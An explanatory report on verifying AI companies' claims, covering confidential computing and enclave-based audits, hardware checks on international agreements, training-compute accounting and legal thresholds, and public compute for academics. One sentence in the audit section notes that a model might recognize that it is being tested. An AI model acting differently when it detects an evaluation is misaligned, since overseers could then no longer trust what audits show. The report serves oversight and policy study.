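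In 2020, enclaves existed on ordinary chips but not on specialized AI accelerators, which companies increasingly used for their most demanding work. Brundage and colleagues gave one measurement of an enclave's effect on training. In an enclave on an ordinary processor, each pass over the data during the training of a small image-recognition network took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, or about 5% longer. The finished network was right 90.8% of the time instead of 92.4%, which means it made about a fifth more mistakes.

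Brundage and colleagues thought that one particularly promising security feature for future AI accelerators would be a guarantee that a model will never leave a specific chip.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Chipmakers have since added security features to AI accelerators, as the 2020 report recommended. Cloud customers can rent Nvidia's H100 accelerator with protection that covers both it and the main processor, an arrangement the industry calls confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud supports it.

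The protection is now fairly cheap. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured its cost on the H100, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured it on the newer B200:

| Chip and task | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| H100, running a language model | 4–8%, and less with longer inputs or more requests at once | Chrapek and colleagues |
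| B200, running a language model with good settings | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, running a language model with poor settings | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training a model together | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

With protection on, the chip does arithmetic almost as fast as before, and the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that goes in and out. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the main processor to the accelerator took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%. Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange encrypted results.

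Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. They used a single machine with eight accelerators, whereas companies train the largest models on many machines. Their figures show that the slowdown from secrecy is acceptable when running a model, but it could be quite different when training one at that scale.

Researchers have published several attacks on enclaves, some of which require physical access to the machine. Attestation is therefore weaker evidence when the company being checked keeps the machine on its own premises.

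### An audit inside an enclave

An enclave could let a company and an auditor work together without trusting each other. The company doesn't want to hand over its model. The auditor doesn't want to hand over the test questions, because the company could train the model to answer them. Schnabl and colleagues designed an audit that protects both:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the program that will run them.
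2. The company and the auditor each use attestation to check the enclave. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. It publishes the result in a public log, with codes that identify the exact model and test but reveal neither.
5. When customers use the model later, another enclave proves to them that it is the model with that result.

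AISI couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI released it. The last step would have let anyone see that the released version had no matching test result, though an enclave couldn't have forced OpenAI to wait.

Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The prototype ran in an enclave on an ordinary processor and produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with about 200 on an unprotected AI chip. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on the AI chip. Using the ordinary processor instead of the AI chip therefore made the test about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave then more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues thought a version for confidential AI chips might cost only about five times as much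 as an ordinary test.

They also had to compress the model, which was already fairly small, to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original. If a company audits a compressed model but releases the full one, a good audit result is only indirect evidence about the released model. Newer chips should reduce this problem, since confidential computing now works across several accelerators.

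Even a perfect enclave can't make a poor test informative. For example, it doesn't stop a model from recognizing the test. The design also suits fixed sets of questions better than open-ended auditing, where a good auditor chooses each question after seeing the last answer. Each additional answer could reveal a little more about the company's model.

In principle, an auditor could run interpretability tools inside an enclave to examine a model's internal activity without possessing the model. The enclave could also search customers' logs for unauthorized actions and add noise to the totals before releasing them. This would combine all three technologies in this section, but the auditor would still depend on interpretability tools that often mislead and on the company to supply complete logs.

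### Hardware checks on international agreements

Similar methods might help countries check compliance with an agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how countries could confirm where AI chips are, check that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and verify that the results of model evaluations are authentic. An audit inside an enclave would help verify those results.

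*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws partly on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a country's declarations are both correct and complete. Attestation is much better suited to checking correctness. If a country declares that 10,000 chips are running only finished models, attestation might prove which programs those chips are running, but it can't prove that the country has no undeclared chips. Finding those would take other methods, such as inspections and records of who bought the chips.

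Attestation also requires trust in the company that made the chip, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledged that this applies to everyone in their audit. A customer may be willing to trust Nvidia or Intel, but the Chinese government has good reason not to rely on a key that an American company controls, and the US government would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggested repeating an audit on several companies' hardware, so that each side can choose which result to believe. But this puts the model and the test in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

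These international schemes are much less mature than confidential computing, which companies already sell. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines chip tracking, inspections and other ways to enforce an agreement, but assesses only their technical feasibility. It does not cover the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, or whether people could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement. A government would have to settle those matters before it let a rival's inspectors or chips monitor its computers.

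## Measuring computing power and funding it for academics

Brundage and colleagues proposed that at least one AI company measure in great detail how much computing power a single project used. If such measurements became normal, auditors could compare the work a company declared with the work its computers were able to do. They also proposed that governments pay for more computing power at universities, because researchers without large computers had trouble checking companies' claims about large models.

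### Why published figures weren't comparable

In 2020, many researchers already reported how much compute they used for their models, but there was no standard way of counting it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Computers can store a number in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and the shorter formats are faster but less exact. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Nvidia's H800 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format and 1,513 trillion in an 8-bit one. If a company reports a million hours on these chips without naming the format, the number of operations could differ by about 50% depending on which of the two it used. Many projects also mix formats within one calculation, or use several kinds of chip.

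Reusing models causes a different problem, because the compute a program needed can then fairly be measured in more than one way. Brundage and colleagues pointed to OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Its developers changed its design repeatedly over about ten months, each time carrying over what it had already learned. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days in total (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). The developers then trained a fresh version with the final design, which took about 150.

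### An estimate for GPT-3

For a language model there is a common rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are word fragments. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

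GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's own figure, in a paper from May 2020, is 3.14 × 10²³. The match proves very little, because OpenAI used the same rule.

A more independent check starts from the hardware. Imagine a company that says it trained a model of this size on 1,000 H800 chips in 15 days. (The real GPT-3 ran on older chips.) Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reached 25% of their top speed. Fifteen days is about 1.3 million seconds, so the total is

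1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.25 × (1.296 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The two estimates agree, so the company's account is plausible. But the result depends heavily on the 25% utilization figure. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for this kind of training, which would put the total between 1.9 and 4.5 × 10²³.

For example, an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a model about the same size as GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. They reported 176 billion parameters, 366 billion tokens and about 1.08 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. The rule gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 32% of what the chips could have done at top speed in that time. That percentage is believable, so BLOOM's published numbers are consistent with each other.

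The rule needs some care with newer models, many of which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so using the larger number would overestimate the compute by a factor of 18. Companies often publish neither number for closed models.

### What a full account would include

The rule covers one successful training run. Brundage and colleagues wanted a "comprehensive" account, which meant as much of the compute relevant to a project as the company could feasibly count. In practice that would include failed runs, small trial models, the generation of artificial training data, the later stages of training, and tests of the finished model. The company would also need a rule for dividing up the compute used to train a model that several projects reuse.

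"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended only a pilot for measuring computing power, and gave reasons for caution even about that. Accounting costs money, the results might be useful only to experts, and a method that worked for one project might fail for another. The paper also left open who should see the figures, since companies would want to keep some of them secret.

None of the leading AI companies appears to have published such a pilot. DeepSeek came fairly close for one model, V3. It reported the chip-hours used in each of three stages of training, 2.788 million in total, and priced them at about $5.6 million. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took $5.6 million as the whole cost of matching American AI. Fears that AI would need fewer chips helped cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in one day in January 2025.

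BLOOM's developers did more to measure their model's carbon footprint. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and colleagues counted the energy its chips used while idle as well as during training, and included the emissions from manufacturing the equipment. But BLOOM was a public project with few secrets to protect, so it provides little evidence about whether a company could do the same.

### Finding work that a company didn't declare

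Suppose the imaginary company rented its 1,000 chips for 60 days but declared only the model that took 15 days to train. An auditor could ask how it had used the chips for the other 45 days. The company might reply that the training had gone badly and used the chips at only 6% of their top speed, so it took all 60 days. To check this, the auditor would need logs of how busy the chips were and which jobs they ran. Chips that can attest to the program they are running would make those logs harder to fake.

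AI companies use most of their compute for something other than producing finished models. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about 10% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. A company may therefore be operating normally even if an auditor can't match 90% of its compute to a released model.

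These percentages are rough. MiniMax's share depends on a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and it falls to about 12% without that model. The percentages also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final training run, so the 90% spent on experiments probably paid for less than 90% of the operations.

A secret training run could still be very hard to see in a company's total computing use. A run that cost $100 million would have been 2% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. An auditor would need a list of individual jobs to find it, so a detailed account of one project is more useful than a precise total.

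Cloud companies could help auditors check how much computing power an AI developer had. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the cloud companies' invoices are a separate record of that computing power. Google's AI researchers mostly use Google's own computers, so an auditor there would have no outside invoices to check against.

METR had a chance to make some of these comparisons during its 2026 investigation inside Anthropic, where it could see data on compute, training and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's progress had sped up. So compute records can help test a claim about the causes of progress. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because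 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Thresholds in law

Governments gave companies a stronger reason to measure the computing power they use for training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 32 times as much as GPT-3. The company then has to notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

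The Commission has also published guidance on how to count training compute. Companies may use several methods, including the 6 × parameters × tokens rule and a calculation based on chips and time, and should aim to be within 30% of the true figure. This provides much of the standardization Brundage and colleagues hoped for, although it came from a regulator rather than a pilot. The public benefits less than the regulator because neither the EU nor California requires companies to publish their totals.

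A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious scenario has 61 models by 2030, and its aggressive scenario has 528. All three projections count only notable models with their own training run, so a law that counts each modified version separately could cover many more.

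The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing by about 4.6 times a year, or tenfold in roughly 18 months. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable, but if companies learn to do more with the same compute, models below the new threshold may be as dangerous as those the old one was meant to catch. METR's finding about Anthropic makes this a practical concern. California plans for it by having a state agency review its definitions every year.

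### What companies disclose in 2026

Outsiders know more about how much compute the leading companies have than about what they do with it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the capacity of five developers into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, which have the same top speed as the H800:

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
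| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Only OpenAI, of the five, has directly disclosed its capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide up the chips.

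In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development. If half of the chips it had at the end of that year ran at 25% of their top speed, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about five days. A training run of that size would use less than 2% of a year's research compute.

No one seems to have published a training compute estimate yet for any closed frontier model released in 2026, although Epoch AI tracks compute in a database of more than 3,200 systems.

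OpenAI has instead begun to publish a measure of what training achieves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) reported the perplexity of OpenAI's models (how poorly they predict text) after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

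Microsoft then ran one of its own models on OpenAI's test text and scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies split text into tokens in the same way, so the scores are directly comparable. This is a more practical standard than most compute figures provide, though each company still measured its own model.

The measure also improves on compute because it falls when a company finds a better method, even if the company uses no more chips. But it covers only the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they are nearly three years apart and most of the improvement came from later training. A regulator that relied on this measure alone would have missed that progress. Compute figures that included the later stages could have reflected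 some of it.

### Why academics might need large computers

Brundage and colleagues wanted people with no financial interest in an AI company to be able to check its claims. Many academic researchers had moved to industry, partly for the computing power. Those who stayed in academia could send questions to a commercial model over the internet, but they often couldn't run a similar model themselves, and some models were too big to run on any single computer.

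With more computing power, academics could build open alternatives to commercial models and examine them freely. They could use AI systems to search automatically for faults in other systems. They could also repeat a company's training run to check whether it took the resources the company reported, which would support the proposal on measuring computing power.

Governments could give researchers credits to spend with cloud companies, use their buying power to negotiate a discount, or build their own computers. Some technology companies already donated compute, but Brundage and colleagues thought this was unreliable in the long term because it depended on the companies' fortunes. They acknowledged in a footnote that public money spent on chips could not be spent on anything else.

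Later research supports their description of the problem. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in 2024 and found that most had access to only a few chips at a time. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic teams had become less common in compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models, and expected academics to play a smaller role in scrutinizing those models as a result. They also found that academics were increasingly working with open models from industry. Their evidence is correlational, though, and high salaries in industry could explain part of the decline in academic teams.

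A few chips can be enough to train a small language model. The original developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, trained it on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that a more efficient setup could do it on four chips in 18 days. But findings about small models don't always hold for large ones.

### The National AI Research Resource

Soon after the 2020 report, Congress ordered a task force to plan an American version of the idea, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students access to computers, data and software. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

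Congress has not provided it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies started a smaller pilot in January 2024, with help from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The first 35 projects received computer time that May. That round gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI, so at first the pilot was fairly close to what Brundage and colleagues had wanted.

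The pilot has since grown to more than 800 projects and more than 25 private partners. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the pilot's successful parts into a lasting service. Senators reintroduced a bill that year to establish NAIRR formally, but NAIRR still had no permanent status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

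NSF also announced a $100 million program for regional AI hubs, starting with up to ten. Very little of that money seems meant for chips, since NSF plans to pay for coordination and training while universities, states, companies and philanthropists contribute the computers. The program's stated purpose is general scientific discovery, so checking companies' claims would be at most a small part of the work.

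### Public money and private money

Britain built Isambard-AI, a £225 million computer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the same generation as the H100. The government promised its AI safety institute priority access to the national research computers, which fits the purpose of the 2020 recommendation better than a general science program does.

In 2024, Canada announced C$2 billion over five years for computing power. It planned to put up to C$1 billion into public computers and up to C$700 million into private data centers, and to use the rest to help smaller companies buy compute.

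Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is $137 million a day. At approximate exchange rates, the public schemes compare with it like this:

| Scheme | Budget | Time OpenAI would take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as the task force proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | 19 days |
| NSF's regional hubs | $100 million | 18 hours |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 2 days |
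| Canada's compute strategy | C$2 billion over five years | 10–11 days |

At 25% of its top speed, Isambard-AI could repeat GPT-3's training in less than three days, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the whole machine more than two years. Renting enough chips for such a run would cost roughly $170–340 million at Denain and Wu's prices, so one experiment could exceed the entire budget of NSF's hubs program.

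No realistic public budget will close this gap, and NSF doesn't expect to close it. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out of" the most powerful systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wanted researchers to have broad access to systems one level down, close enough to the most powerful ones that researchers could still develop a promising idea further.

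### Is compute what academics lack?

Checking a model usually takes far less compute than training it. Running 10,000 prompts through GPT-3, with 1,000 tokens for each prompt and answer combined, would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one ninety-thousandth of its training compute. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that training takes more compute than running a model, but assumed that more compute would generally help. A small budget can pay for many ordinary tests.

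Some claims cost more to test. If a company says its model can't help make biological weapons because it removed the relevant documents from the training data, the most direct test is to train one model with those documents and one without. In 2025 researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They found filtering the data made the models much harder to retrain for dangerous uses. Testing whether that holds for a model a hundred times larger would require a much more expensive training run.

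For closed models, access is often a bigger obstacle than compute. However many chips a university has, it can't examine a model whose owner refuses to share it, or repeat a training run without the data and the method. The deep access that auditors are beginning to negotiate would therefore be more useful than compute for checking a particular company's claims. Compute is more useful for studying open models and finding out which kinds of claims are believable. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended both access and compute.

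Public funding could also strengthen the companies it is meant to hold to account. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research organizations critical of the industry, warned that NAIRR could entrench the big cloud companies by paying to use their computers. In Canada's program, for example, the first large award, up to C$240 million, went to the AI company Cohere for compute at a data center that the American cloud company CoreWeave would run.

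Donated compute creates a more direct conflict of interest. A researcher whose project runs on Microsoft's credits has some reason not to upset Microsoft, and is therefore less impartial than Brundage and colleagues intended. Public computers such as Isambard-AI avoid that dependence, although the government still has to buy the chips from Nvidia. If a government prefers cloud credits, it can at least let researchers choose among several providers, so that nobody has to test a company's model on that company's machines.
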